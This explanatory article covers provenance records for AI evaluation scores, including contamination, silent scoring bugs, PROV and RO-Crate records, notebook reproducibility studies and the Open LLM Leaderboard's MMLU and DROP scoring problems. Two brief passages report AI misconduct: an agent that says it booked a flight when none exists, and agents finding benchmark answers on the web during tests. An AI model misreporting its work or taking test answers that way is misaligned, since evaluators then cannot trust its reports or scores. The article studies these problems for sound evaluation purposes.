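# Provenance Records for AI Evaluation Results: Whether They Catch Contamination and Scoring Errors

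## What stands behind an evaluation score, and how it goes wrong

In an AI evaluation, software sends a fixed set of questions or tasks to a model, compares the replies with reference answers and reports a number, most often the percentage correct. A benchmark is a public test of this kind, including its questions and scoring rule. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, companies use them to choose products, and governments have started to use them when judging risk.

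An evaluation score depends on the model, the questions and their wording, the settings, the software and the marking. The *provenance* of a score is the history of which inputs and steps produced it and who carried them out. A *lineage record* stores this history in machine-readable form and links the score to the exact version of everything used to produce it. Scientific computing has a standard vocabulary for such records, the World Wide Web Consortium's PROV model, but AI evaluation has less to build on. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, open until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

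Provenance records might help with two kinds of failure. One is contamination, in which the model is exposed to the test answers. The other is a scoring error, in which a mistake in the evaluation setup gives uncontaminated responses the wrong score.

### One score from start to finish

In a benchmark of 1,000 multiple-choice chemistry questions, for example, the *evaluation harness*, the software that runs the test, puts each question into a *prompt template*, a fixed wording that tells the model how to answer. It sends the completed prompt to one version of the model under chosen settings, such as a limit on reply length. The model works in a *test environment*, which determines what else it can reach, such as files and programs, and may include the web. The harness stores the replies. *Scoring code* then extracts the chosen letter from each reply and checks it against the *answer key*.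 *Concepts & Architecture*, the documentation of the widely used lm-evaluation-harness, divides this last step into filtering a reply, scoring it, merging repeated runs and aggregating.

Suppose the code marks 812 replies correct. The laboratory divides by 1,000 and publishes 81.2%. Now change one thing at a time, starting from the same run each time:

| Stage | The change | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
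| Test items and answer key | Someone repairs 15 wrong entries in the key. The model had given the true answer to 13 of them and matched the wrong entry on 2. | 823 of 1,000 | 82.3% |
| Prompt template | The line asking for a final letter goes missing. The scoring code can no longer read 49 of the correct replies. | 763 of 1,000 | 76.3% |
| Model and settings | The reply limit drops from 4,000 to 1,000 tokens (word fragments). 70 correct replies now stop before the answer. | 742 of 1,000 | 74.2% |
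| Harness | The model's server turns away 30 requests, and the harness files the error messages as wrong answers. 24 would have been right. | 788 of 1,000 | 78.8% |
| Test environment | Web search is on. The model finds a page with the answers to 120 questions, 40 of which it would have missed. | 852 of 1,000 | 85.2% |
| Stored outputs | The job restarts halfway and saves 50 replies twice, 44 of them correct. | 856 of 1,050 | 81.5% |
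| Scoring code | The code takes the first letter in a reply instead of the last. 57 right answers become wrong and 6 wrong ones become right. | 761 of 1,000 | 76.1% |
| Aggregation | The laboratory leaves 40 unreadable replies out of the total. | 812 of 960 | 84.6% |
| Published number | Someone swaps two digits while copying. | 812 of 1,000 | 82.1% |

The model's chemistry knowledge is the same in every row, but someone who sees only the percentage can't tell these changes from a better or worse model.

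### How much the stages matter in practice

Real pipelines can swing much further than that. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and 48,662 questions, altering a single setting at a time where they could. They write the score of a model m as a chain of functions:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The prompt specification P takes the dataset D as input. The inference procedure I obtains replies from the model, E extracts and scores the answers, and A aggregates the scores. The result therefore depends on each of these components as well as the model, and an error in one step carries through all the later steps.

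The check of the answer keys started from questions where the models' majority answer disagreed with the key. An automated verifier looked up 998 of these questions in authoritative sources and confirmed that 238 had wrong keys. The error rate across whole benchmarks is presumably much lower, because these questions were already suspect.

Prompts did more damage. CyberMetric, one of the eight benchmarks, showed models the desired format as "ANSWER: X". One model copied the placeholder back, another continued writing the instructions, and two returned mostly empty replies. One of those two scored 1.0%, against a median of 91.9% for the unaffected models. A format mismatch can have the same effect even when the wording is ordinary. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), models trained on a particular chat layout may fail dramatically when the test sends them raw text.

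SecEval limited each reply to five tokens, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The scoring code then searched the error messages for answer letters, and accidental matches produced a score of 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16, the same model scored 81.4%.

RedSage-Bench applies three scoring rules to the same replies, and none is designated as official. The model Primus-Merged gets 0.3% under exact matching and 80.0% under a rule that checks only how the reply begins. On another task, Gemma-4 gave two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. The benchmark's own rule drops unreadable replies from the total, so it gives a score of 100%, while counting every question gives 0.2%.

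These are extreme cases, and Berriche and colleagues chose cybersecurity partly because faults are easy to observe there. The variation can be modest in simpler evaluations. For *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research organisation Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one open model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain with so few questions.

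Tests of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, are more sensitive to setup. Replacing the scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions, changed GPT-5's result on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%. For open models, Epoch AI found the greatest variation between hosting companies. Some hosts cut replies short, some enforced lower length limits than they advertised, and one never received the requested reasoning effort level, so all three levels performed alike.

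Outsiders can seldom reconstruct such choices from a benchmark's documentation. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of their eight benchmarks. Of these 72 settings, the documentation left 36 undefined and conflicted with the released material on 8 more.

### Errors that raise no alarm

A *silent pipeline error* changes scores without causing a crash or a warning. Evaluation software is prone to these errors because its output is an average, and a wrong average can look plausible. For example, a broken scoring function may return 0.74 instead of 0.79.

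*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 16,560 issues that users and developers had filed about 57 harnesses. About 8% concerned code that ran normally but gave a wrong result. One issue involved a function in the Hugging Face Evaluate library that was meant to measure how well a predicted image region overlaps the true one. It instead computed recall, the share of the true region that the prediction covers, and so ignored everything the prediction wrongly included. The numbers looked plausible until a user compared them with those from another implementation. In a different harness, Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on a trivia test when one program ran the model and 0.070 when another did.

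The 8% includes only errors that somebody noticed. Fewer than one in ten of the harnesses can raise an alert when a score drops between runs, so the true share of silent errors is probably higher, by an unknown amount.

### How the answers reach the model

*Training contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers. The model can then recall answers it should have worked out, even if every stage of the test run is in order. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, notes that training on a benchmark's contents, or merely its format, may raise scores above what a system would get on unseen data. It suggests keeping questions or answers private.

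*Run-time leakage* happens when the model gets the answers through its environment or the web during the test, as in the example with the 120 questions. Epoch AI warns that an agent with web access may find the original dataset, or a site that has copied parts of it, and that evaluators must keep adding to their list of blocked sites.

Run-time leakage leaves traces in the *trajectory*, the full log of an agent's steps, tool calls and outputs on one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this log from the outcome, the state of the environment when the agent stops. An agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, so a complete record needs both. The decisive evidence of training contamination is in the training data, which outside testers can rarely inspect.

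### Pinned versions and hashes

A lineage record has to identify each input unambiguously, and ordinary names are too imprecise for that. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Cards* that a model may appear as gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 or OpenAI GPT-4 depending on who reports the result. A provider can also replace a model without changing its name.

A *pinned version* is a reference to one fixed version of a model, dataset or program, such as a dated release. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that none of the twelve papers fully specified its harness, mainly because they identified their test environments by repository tags. A tag is a label that someone can later move to different contents, so it doesn't pin a version.

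A *content hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, solves part of the problem. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash from a file of any size. *Geist in the Machine* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, shows that a basic lineage record needs little information. Each new score is stored with hashes of the dialogue log and the configuration, the version of the marking rubric, the name of the judging model and the exact version of the code.

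Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but not that their contents are correct. If the answer key gives B for question 417 but the correct answer is C, every laboratory that downloads the key will compute the same hash, confirm that it has the official file, and mark the correct answer wrong. Khare adds in *A benchmark result without lineage is just a screenshot* that a hash does not establish who made a file or when, or whether the log captured everything that mattered. Establishing who made a file requires an *attestation*, a signed or cryptographically proved statement that a given computation ran on given inputs.

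### Provenance, reproducibility and validity

A result is reproducible if someone can repeat the run and get the same result. Good provenance makes this easier, but neither guarantees the other. A company can withdraw or alter a hosted model, and then nobody can repeat the run even if its record is flawless. Berriche and colleagues logged the time of each run on hosted models for this reason. Reproducibility also doesn't make a result correct, since the faulty overlap function returns the same wrong number every time.

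Validity concerns the test itself. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines construct validity as whether an evaluation measures the concept it claims to measure, and external validity as whether the results carry over to real conditions. The chemistry score could have flawless provenance records and still reflect how well the model memorized the names of compounds. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. The pipeline worked as its designers intended, but their definition of a correct answer was at fault.

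### Three questions for a wrong score

A lineage record might help with a wrong score in three ways. It might *flag* the error, so that somebody knows to look, *locate* the error at a particular stage, or allow *re-scoring*, which means computing the score again from stored outputs without rerunning the model.

The answers can differ because each depends on something different. Flagging an error requires comparing the record with an earlier run, another laboratory's record or a stated setting, because a wrong value in a single record can look the same as a right one. Locating the error requires a field for the stage where it occurred. Re-scoring requires the raw replies, and works only if the error is in the answer key or was introduced after the model wrote the replies.

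In the chemistry example, the switch from last letter to first is easy to notice, trace and correct. The hash of the scoring code differs from the previous run's, which signals a possible problem and identifies the code as its source, and the laboratory can rescore the stored replies to recover the 812. The shortened reply limit is just as easy to notice, but the missing answers were never written, so the laboratory has to pay for a new run. The 15 wrong keys are harder to notice because the hash matches every earlier one and nothing looks wrong until a chemist reads the questions, but correcting the score to 823 then takes seconds.

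Leakage through the web is harder to undo. By searching the trajectories, the laboratory can find the 120 questions the model looked up and drop them, which leaves 732 correct out of 880, or 83.2%. That is a fair score on a shorter test, but it differs from the original run's 81.2%, and no log records how the model would have answered the dropped questions without the web. Training contamination is even harder to undo, because the laboratory may not know which questions to drop.

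Re-scoring also requires agreement on the scoring rule. One task in the audit by Berriche and colleagues asks which hacker group carried out an attack, and the released scoring code also gives credit for related groups. Qwen3.6 scores 62% under that rule and 32% under strict scoring. A lineage record can state which rule the laboratory used, but people still have to decide which one suits the task's purpose.

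The same audit gives a rough idea of how often stored outputs are enough. Of the 15 recurring faults it lists, the team could measure the effect of five by re-scoring alone, all of them in extraction, scoring or aggregation. Correcting faults in prompts, length limits and other generation settings requires new replies. When the team moved all eight benchmarks to one standard pipeline, the rankings on five of them were reordered more by changes in how models generated replies than by changes in extraction. For a good share of wrong scores, a lineage record could therefore show what went wrong, but the laboratory would still have to run the model again.

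## Provenance standards from scientific computing, applied to one score

Researchers in fields such as genomics and climate science have long had to trace computed results back through many programs and datasets. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a vocabulary for this purpose, in April 2013. According to Dublin Core, which maintains metadata standards, PROV has twelve documents, four of them formal W3C Recommendations. PROV isn't specific to any field, so its terms can describe a newspaper chart, a used car or a benchmark score.

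### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a data model with three basic types. An *entity* is a physical, digital or conceptual thing "with some fixed aspects", such as a file. An *activity* happens over time and acts on entities, such as running a program. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software.

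Relations connect these types. Their names are in the past tense because a PROV record covers only what has already happened.

| Relation | Meaning | Example from a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity made use of an entity | The grading step used the answer key |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity produced an entity | The grading step produced the score |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity came from another or changed because of it | The score came from the stored replies |
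| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity | The laboratory ran the grading step |

Together the statements form a graph, with arrows pointing from each result back to whatever produced it. In an example from W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger named Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She follows the record back from the chart and finds two steps, one that combined a government dataset with a list of regions and one that drew the graphic. Derek, of Chart Generators Inc, carried out both. Betty now knows which files to check and whom to ask, but it was the chart that made her suspicious. PROV has no term for whether a step was correct, so the record alone would not have alerted her.

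Derivation is harder to record than use. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint but never applies it. The artist used the paint while working, but the painting does not derive from it. PROV sets no test for derivation, so whoever writes the record has to decide. Similarly, an evaluation harness might load a file of worked examples that a faulty template then leaves out of the prompt. Software that logs every opened file would correctly record that the run used the examples, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the model saw them.

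### A record for the chemistry score

The example here is the invented chemistry benchmark, on which a model answered 812 of 1,000 questions correctly. The record below is in PROV-N, a notation that W3C designed for human readers. The prefix "ex:" marks names made up for this example, the hashes are shortened, and a dash stands for an optional detail the laboratory omitted.

```
entity(ex:questions-v3, [ex:sha256="5c1e..."])
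entity(ex:key-v3,       [ex:sha256="90c7..."])
entity(ex:prompt-v2,    [ex:sha256="d21a..."])
entity(ex:settings-v7,  [ex:replyLimit=4000, ex:webSearch="off"])
entity(ex:model-x,      [ex:provider="Example AI", ex:release="2026-10-14"])
entity(ex:scorer-v4,    [ex:sha256="7fe3...", ex:rule="last letter"])
entity(ex:replies-A,    [ex:sha256="b8d0...", ex:count=1000])
entity(ex:score-A,      [ex:correct=812, ex:total=1000])

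activity(ex:answering-A, 2026-11-03T09:00:00, 2026-11-03T11:20:00)
activity(ex:grading-A,   2026-11-03T11:21:00, 2026-11-03T11:22:00)

agent(ex:lab,        [prov:type='prov:Organization'])
agent(ex:harness-v9, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])

used(ex:answering-A, ex:questions-v3, -)
used(ex:answering-A, ex:prompt-v2, -)
used(ex:answering-A, ex:settings-v7, -)
used(ex:answering-A, ex:model-x, -)
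wasGeneratedBy(ex:replies-A, ex:answering-A, -)

used(ex:grading-A, ex:replies-A, -)
used(ex:grading-A, ex:key-v3, -)
used(ex:grading-A, ex:scorer-v4, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:score-A, ex:grading-A, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:score-A, ex:replies-A)

wasAssociatedWith(ex:answering-A, ex:lab, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:answering-A, ex:harness-v9, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:grading-A, ex:lab, -)
```

The record divides the evaluation into two activities. In the first, the model answers the questions, and in the second, the scoring code grades the stored replies. To record a re-scoring, the laboratory adds another grading activity that uses the same replies.

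The laboratory can store the same statements as RDF, a general format for graphs, and search them with the query language SPARQL. The first query finds every score that depends on one version of the scoring code. Words that begin with a question mark are blanks for the computer to fill in.

```
SELECT ?score WHERE {
  ?grading prov:used ex:scorer-v4 .
  ?score prov:wasGeneratedBy ?grading .
}
```

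Suppose a developer releases version 5 of the scorer, and a colleague later notices that it reads the first letter in a reply instead of the last. The laboratory can query for "scorer-v5" to list all the scores it has to correct.

The second query compares two runs by tracing score A back through every step and listing the inputs that score B does not share.

```
SELECT ?input WHERE {
  ex:score-A (prov:wasGeneratedBy/prov:used)+ ?input .
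  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ex:score-B (prov:wasGeneratedBy/prov:used)+ ?input .
  }
}
```

Applied to three of the faults from the chemistry example, the comparison gives these results:

| Run compared with A | Score | Inputs that differ |
|---|---|---|
| B: version 5 of the scorer grades the same replies | 76.1% | Scoring code |
| C: the reply limit is 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000 | 74.2% | Settings, replies |
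| D: the model's server turns away 30 requests | 78.8% | Replies |

The query identifies the cause for run B. For run C it returns two items, the settings and the replies, and the settings are the most likely cause because they come first in the graph. Run D is less clear because its questions, prompt, settings and model all match those of run A, but its replies differ. The difference could come from a fault during the run or from ordinary variation in the model's output. A count of failed requests, stored with the answering activity, would settle which, but PROV doesn't require one.

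PROV requires so little that a valid statement can give the time a score was created without naming the activity that produced it. The standard also allows the same situation to be described in different ways. The record above lists the harness as an agent, but the comparison query follows only "used" relations, so it would miss a change of harness version. Another laboratory might list the harness as an input, or give the same answer key a different name. Queries across laboratories therefore work only if everyone follows the same conventions, and these queries should match files by hash instead of by name.

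A laboratory can catch some errors without an earlier run to compare against. In PROV, a record that associates an agent with an activity can include a *plan*, the steps the agent intended to follow, and W3C suggests using it to validate what happened. If the laboratory's plan for run C specified a reply limit of 4,000 tokens, a short program could flag the recorded limit of 1,000 before anyone published the score. The check would not catch an error in the plan itself. If the plan called for reading the first letter, the faulty scorer would pass.

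### Keeping the files with the record

A PROV graph identifies files but does not preserve them. RO-Crate, a packaging format for research data, addresses this. A crate is a folder with a top-level metadata file that describes the contents and how they relate, using terms from Schema.org, a vocabulary for describing things on the web. *Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* (2021) describes a crate as a container for both a workflow definition (the planned steps of a computation) and a particular execution of that workflow.

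The Workflow Run RO-Crate extension covers executions in more detail. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) presents three versions of it. Process Run Crate describes one or more programs that contributed to a result, even if a person started each of them by hand. Workflow Run Crate describes a predefined workflow as a single unit, with its inputs and outputs. Provenance Run Crate adds the individual steps and the files that pass between them. For the chemistry benchmark, only Provenance Run Crate would be sure to show the stored replies, because they are produced between the questions and the score.

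A crate's terms translate fairly well into PROV. Its "object", meaning an input, corresponds exactly to PROV's "used", and its "result" corresponds closely to "wasGeneratedBy". The match is looser for "instrument", the software that performs a step. A crate can also record whether a step completed or failed, along with an error message, which covers crashes but not silent pipeline errors.

A crate can link to large or confidential files instead of containing them, so a benchmark's owner could publish a record that identifies the exact answer key without disclosing the answers.

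Leo and colleagues tested the format on a workflow that uses deep-learning models to find cancer in images of prostate tissue. They ran it with two workflow engines, which are programs that carry out a series of steps and pass files from one to the next. The two crates described the computation in essentially the same way, and a tool called runcrate could rerun both automatically. Both engines had renamed the input files after their hashes to avoid clashes. The image format depends on matching file names, so the rerun needed the original names, which the crates also contained. It also helped that the workflow specified containers, which are packaged copies of the software environment for each step. The team concludes that its format can support reproducibility but can't ensure it.

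Another of their examples, closer to an AI evaluation, is a pipeline that prepares tissue images, trains a model on some of them and tests it on the rest. In the paper's listing, a single file of prepared images goes into both the training step and the test step. The file contains separate training and test sets, so a search for training contamination that looked for files feeding both steps would give a false alarm. The details of the split are in additional provenance files. The listing gives the inputs of the test step as the images and a configuration file, and the trained weights appear only as outputs of training, so the listing alone doesn't show which saved version of the model the team tested.

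### How tools capture provenance

Workflow engines can produce much of a record automatically, because they already control which step receives which file. Six engines had adopted Workflow Run RO-Crate when Leo and colleagues wrote their paper. Galaxy, a web platform for biologists, lets users export a crate after a run. The record's coverage depends on what the engine tracks. Autosubmit, an engine for climate research, doesn't track inputs and outputs, so users have to add them by hand. Sapporo passes workflows to other engines without reading them, and can list the files but not which parameter each one supplied.

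OpenLineage, an open standard for data pipelines, works similarly. Scheduling and processing systems such as Airflow and Spark send a message when a job starts, finishes or fails, and the message names the job, the run and the datasets it read and wrote. These messages work well for tracking a table through a company's systems, but they include less detail about individual prompts and replies unless a developer adds fields for them.

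MLflow, a popular tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, relies mainly on instrumented code, meaning that developers add commands to their programs to log settings, results and files. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) object in *yProv4ML* that such tools store data in proprietary formats and pay little attention to lineage. An MLflow run can hold a score and a list of settings without showing how the settings produced the score. Their own library, yProv4ML, has similar commands but writes its output in PROV's JSON format. It saves some information automatically, including environment variables and the required libraries. Developers have to log most of the rest, so the record won't contain the scoring rule if they forget to log it.

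Teams that already use MLflow can convert their records to PROV afterwards. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes MLflow2PROV, which builds a PROV graph from MLflow data and the code's Git history. *Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning* (2020) describes PROV-ML, an earlier extension of PROV that adds terms for the stages of machine learning and distinguishes planned stages from those that took place.

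*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents. It treats each call to a model as an activity that uses a prompt and a model and generates a response, and it links the call to the tool that needed it. To capture this, a developer adds a one-line marker above each tool's code and wraps the model. The software then stores the tool's inputs and outputs, the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and parameters such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are.

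The team designed the system around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses the control settings for each layer. Each decision affects the next, so one bad choice can affect the rest of the print. With the graph, an engineer could trace a faulty layer back to the prompt and data behind the first bad decision. Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. They show that such queries are possible but don't measure how many errors engineers find with them.

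People can also write records by hand, and for some steps they have to. A harness can log that it calculated 81.2%, but it can't detect that someone later typed 82.1% into a paper. Handwritten records depend on memory and patience, though, so it makes sense to automate as much as possible. An evaluation harness is well placed to do this because, like a workflow engine, it already handles the questions, prompts, replies and scoring code. It still needs agreed names for these items, because PROV has no terms for an answer key or a prompt template. Every Eval Ever, a newer format for sharing evaluation results, has its own schema.

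### What happened when researchers reran old analyses

Users of Taverna, a workflow engine, shared their scientific workflows on the myExperiment website. In tests, as many as 80% of these workflows failed to run or to produce the same results. *Why workflows break* (Zhao, Gomez-Perez and colleagues, 2012) attributes this kind of decay largely to the volatility of the resources that workflows rely on, and also to missing example data and software environments.

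These workflows were formal, machine-readable descriptions of each step, but many broke because they called outside services that later changed or disappeared. Evaluations that use a model on a company's servers have the same weakness.

In the largest study of this kind, *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019), Pimentel, Murta and colleagues collected about 1.4 million Jupyter notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub. These notebooks are documents that combine code, text and results. The team selected 863,878 Python notebooks with a clear execution order and tried to run each one, with a limit of five minutes. If a notebook came with a list of the software packages it needed, the team installed those. Otherwise they used Anaconda, a standard collection of more than 100 scientific packages.

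Only 24.11% of the notebooks ran without errors, and 4.03% produced the same results as before. The most common problem was a missing package, which stopped 29% of them. Another 15% referred to a variable that didn't exist, often because someone had run the code out of order or deleted part of it. In 13%, the code could not find or read a file.

Many authors had tried to document their software, with limited success. Of the 118,483 notebooks with a list of packages, 75,059 failed at installation. Missing packages were a more common cause of failure for notebooks with a list (45%) than for those without one (31%). This suggests that many of the lists were incomplete, not that lists are harmful, since the notebooks without one had the benefit of Anaconda's large collection. A record that someone writes by hand and never tests can easily omit something essential.

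Of the 208,323 notebooks that ran successfully, 173,487 (83%) gave results different from the stored ones, so finishing without an error is weak evidence that a run reproduced the original. Some of the differences may be harmless, such as a new date or random number, and Pimentel and colleagues note that their choice of execution order may have contributed. According to *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), the team later raised the reproducibility rate from 4.90% to 15.04% by trying different orders.

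Notebooks from published research also often fail to reproduce, though they might be expected to do better than those on GitHub, which include plenty of homework and abandoned experiments. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) reports two rounds of testing on notebooks linked to articles in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. In the earlier round, the researchers found 4,169 Python notebooks with declared packages and could install all the packages for 2,684 of them. Of those 2,684, 396 ran without errors and 245 (9%) gave identical results.

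None of these studies compared similar analyses with and without provenance records, so they can't show how much difference a good record makes. They do show which gaps cause problems. A lineage record could fill several of those gaps, including package versions, execution order and the location of data files, but it couldn't restore an outside service that has shut down.

### The chemistry scripts that depended on the operating system

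A 2019 case shows that a software environment can change a result without warning. Philip Williams and colleagues at the University of Hawai'i at Mānoa were working out the structures of natural products from cyanobacteria by comparing measured nuclear magnetic resonance signals with signals calculated for each candidate structure. They used scripts that other chemists had published in 2014. ChemistryViews reported that the calculated values depended on which computer the team used.

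A molecule can take several shapes, and for each shape the scripts had to combine a file containing its energy with another containing its calculated signals. They paired the files by their position in a list, which worked only if the operating system sorted both kinds in the same way. On some systems it didn't, so the scripts matched the energy of one shape with the signals of another.

Suppose, for example, that a molecule spends 90% of its time in a shape with a signal at 3.0 parts per million (ppm) and 10% in a shape with a signal at 4.0 ppm. The correct average is 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 3.1 ppm. If the files are swapped, the script calculates 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 3.9 ppm, which also looks plausible.

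The team got correct results on Windows 10 and one version of macOS, but not on Ubuntu 16 or another version of macOS. The errors were under 1 ppm, but Chemistry World noted that they could be larger for other molecules. Other papers had cited the scripts more than 150 times, though some may not have used the code.

A lineage record from one computer would not have flagged this error. With records from two computers, the comparison query would have shown the same scripts and data but different operating systems, which would have narrowed the search considerably. Fixing the error would not have required new quantum-chemical calculations, because the original output files were still usable and only needed to be paired correctly.

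Records would have been most valuable for the papers already in print. Authors seldom state which operating system they used, so readers can't tell which results are affected. With records, readers could have searched for every result produced with these scripts on a Linux computer and had a list to check. The records would have to include the version of the operating system, because the scripts worked on one version of macOS but not the other. Williams and colleagues also changed the scripts so that they sort the files themselves and warn users about possible problems. That check can catch the error on the first run, without a second record for comparison.

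### Hosted models, random replies and judging models

The scientific standards depend on researchers being able to identify their inputs. This is often impossible when a company hosts the model on its own servers, because an outside laboratory doesn't have the weights file and so can't compute its hash. W3C acknowledges that describing the provenance of something that changes, such as the data behind a daily weather report, is difficult. For a web page that people keep editing, W3C recommends treating each version as a separate entity and linking it to the page in general. A laboratory could do the same for a hosted model, but only if the provider reveals when the version changes.

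PROV-AGENT has the same limitation. It stores a hosted model's provider, name and parameters, and Souza and colleagues' sample code identifies the model only as "gpt-4o". If the provider replaced the model behind that name, comparing two runs would show different replies and no other change, as with run D and its rejected requests.

Random replies make it harder to interpret any such difference. The notebook studies counted a result as reproduced if the output matched the original, but a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. For the chemistry benchmark, it is possible to calculate how far the score might move by chance. If the model's answers to different questions vary independently, the standard deviation of the score from one run to the next is at most

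√(0.812 × 0.188 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0124,

or about 1.2 percentage points. For the difference between two runs, the limit is about 1.7 points. The true figure is probably lower, because a model will get some questions right every time and others wrong every time. Without repeated runs, however, the laboratory has only this upper limit to go on. Run D scored 2.4 points below run A, which is less than two standard deviations at that limit, so the laboratory could easily dismiss it as chance. Run C was 7 points lower and would stand out. PROV can represent each repeated run as a separate activity, but the laboratory has to decide how many runs to pay for and how large a difference deserves an investigation.

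Some evaluations also use a second model as a judge, for example to grade essays or explanations that have no single correct wording. The record should then include the judge's prompt, settings and model version. Re-scoring also becomes less certain, because a judging model may give the same reply a different mark the second time, whereas a program that extracts the last letter always gives the same mark. If the laboratory stores the judge's responses, it can correct a mistake in the final calculation without running the judge again. To correct a mistake in the judge's instructions, it has to repeat the grading, and the provider may have withdrawn the original judge by then.

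PROV can represent a judging model as an entity, an agent or both, and PROV-AGENT has terms for the model's prompts and responses. Neither can show whether a verdict was right. To check that, the laboratory needs independent evidence, such as a sample of replies that human experts have also graded.

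## The Open LLM Leaderboard: how scoring code changed the results

Ordinary scoring programs can make errors, just as judging models can. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that the model-hosting company Hugging Face launched in 2023, used such programs to score thousands of models, and they distorted the results on three occasions. The leaderboard ran lm-evaluation-harness, which the research group EleutherAI maintains, and Hugging Face published the version it used. The leaderboard is no longer active, but its history is a good test of how much recording the version helps.

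### Three ways to mark an MMLU answer

In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores on the leaderboard than in Meta's paper. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares the MMLU scores that the same models received from three programs: the original code from UC Berkeley, Stanford's HELM, and the leaderboard's harness.

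The prompts differed slightly; for example, the harness left out the line that names the subject. The scoring rules differed more. The original code compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. HELM lets the model generate text and accepts it only if it matches the correct letter. The harness compared the probabilities of the four full answers, each a letter followed by its text.

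One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into muscle cells. The correct answer is A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4", and option C is the shorter "via hexokinase". With invented probabilities, a model's view of the four options might look like this:

| Option | Letter | Text, given the letter | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
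| D | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

The model assigns the remaining 0.35 probability to the word "The", as the start of a sentence. The original code picks A and awards the point. The harness picks C because the model assigns a higher probability to C's short text once the letter is written. Under HELM's rule, the model's output begins with "The", so it scores zero.

Over the whole test, the choice of program changed both the scores and the ranking:

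| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

LLaMA-65B scores higher than Falcon-40B under two of the programs and lower under the harness. Falcon-7B does no better than guessing under the original code but scores almost ten points higher under the harness. Some models went up and others down, so no fixed correction could have converted one set of scores into another.

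The published version helped people narrow the source of the gap to one program, but they still had to work out which part of it mattered. In the forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, one user identified the leaderboard's *commit*, an identifier for one exact state of the code, and reported that a later commit scored LLaMA models about five points higher on average. The user blamed the way the harness split text into tokens, while Hugging Face's explanation centred on prompts and scoring rules.

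Using the same commit doesn't guarantee the same score, either. In another thread, *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*, a user ran LLaMA-7B with the commit Hugging Face had given and got 0.356 on MMLU, while the leaderboard had shown 0.383.

EleutherAI's contributors changed the harness to follow the original method, and Hugging Face then ran all the models again. Stored full-answer probabilities would not have been enough for re-scoring, because nobody can calculate the probability of the letter alone (0.30) from the probability of the full answer (0.15). The new prompt could also have changed the model's probabilities.

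### Why Hugging Face withdrew DROP

In November 2023, the leaderboard gained three more tests. *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (clefourrier, 2023) announced that Hugging Face had run them on more than 2,000 models. One was DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs), in which a model answers questions about a passage by counting, sorting or calculating.

Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP. Hugging Face had expected models that did well on the leaderboard's four older tests to do well on DROP too, but only a few did. *Open LLM Leaderboard*, the company's account of the investigation, describes two faults.

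The first concerned normalisation, in which the scoring code puts replies and reference answers into a common form before comparing them. In one example the correct answer was 10. The model wrote 10, left a blank line, and began a new passage about a census, imitating the layout of the examples in its prompt. The code did not separate the number from the word after the line break, so it never converted 10 to the standard form 10.0 and found no match with the 10.0 in the answer key.

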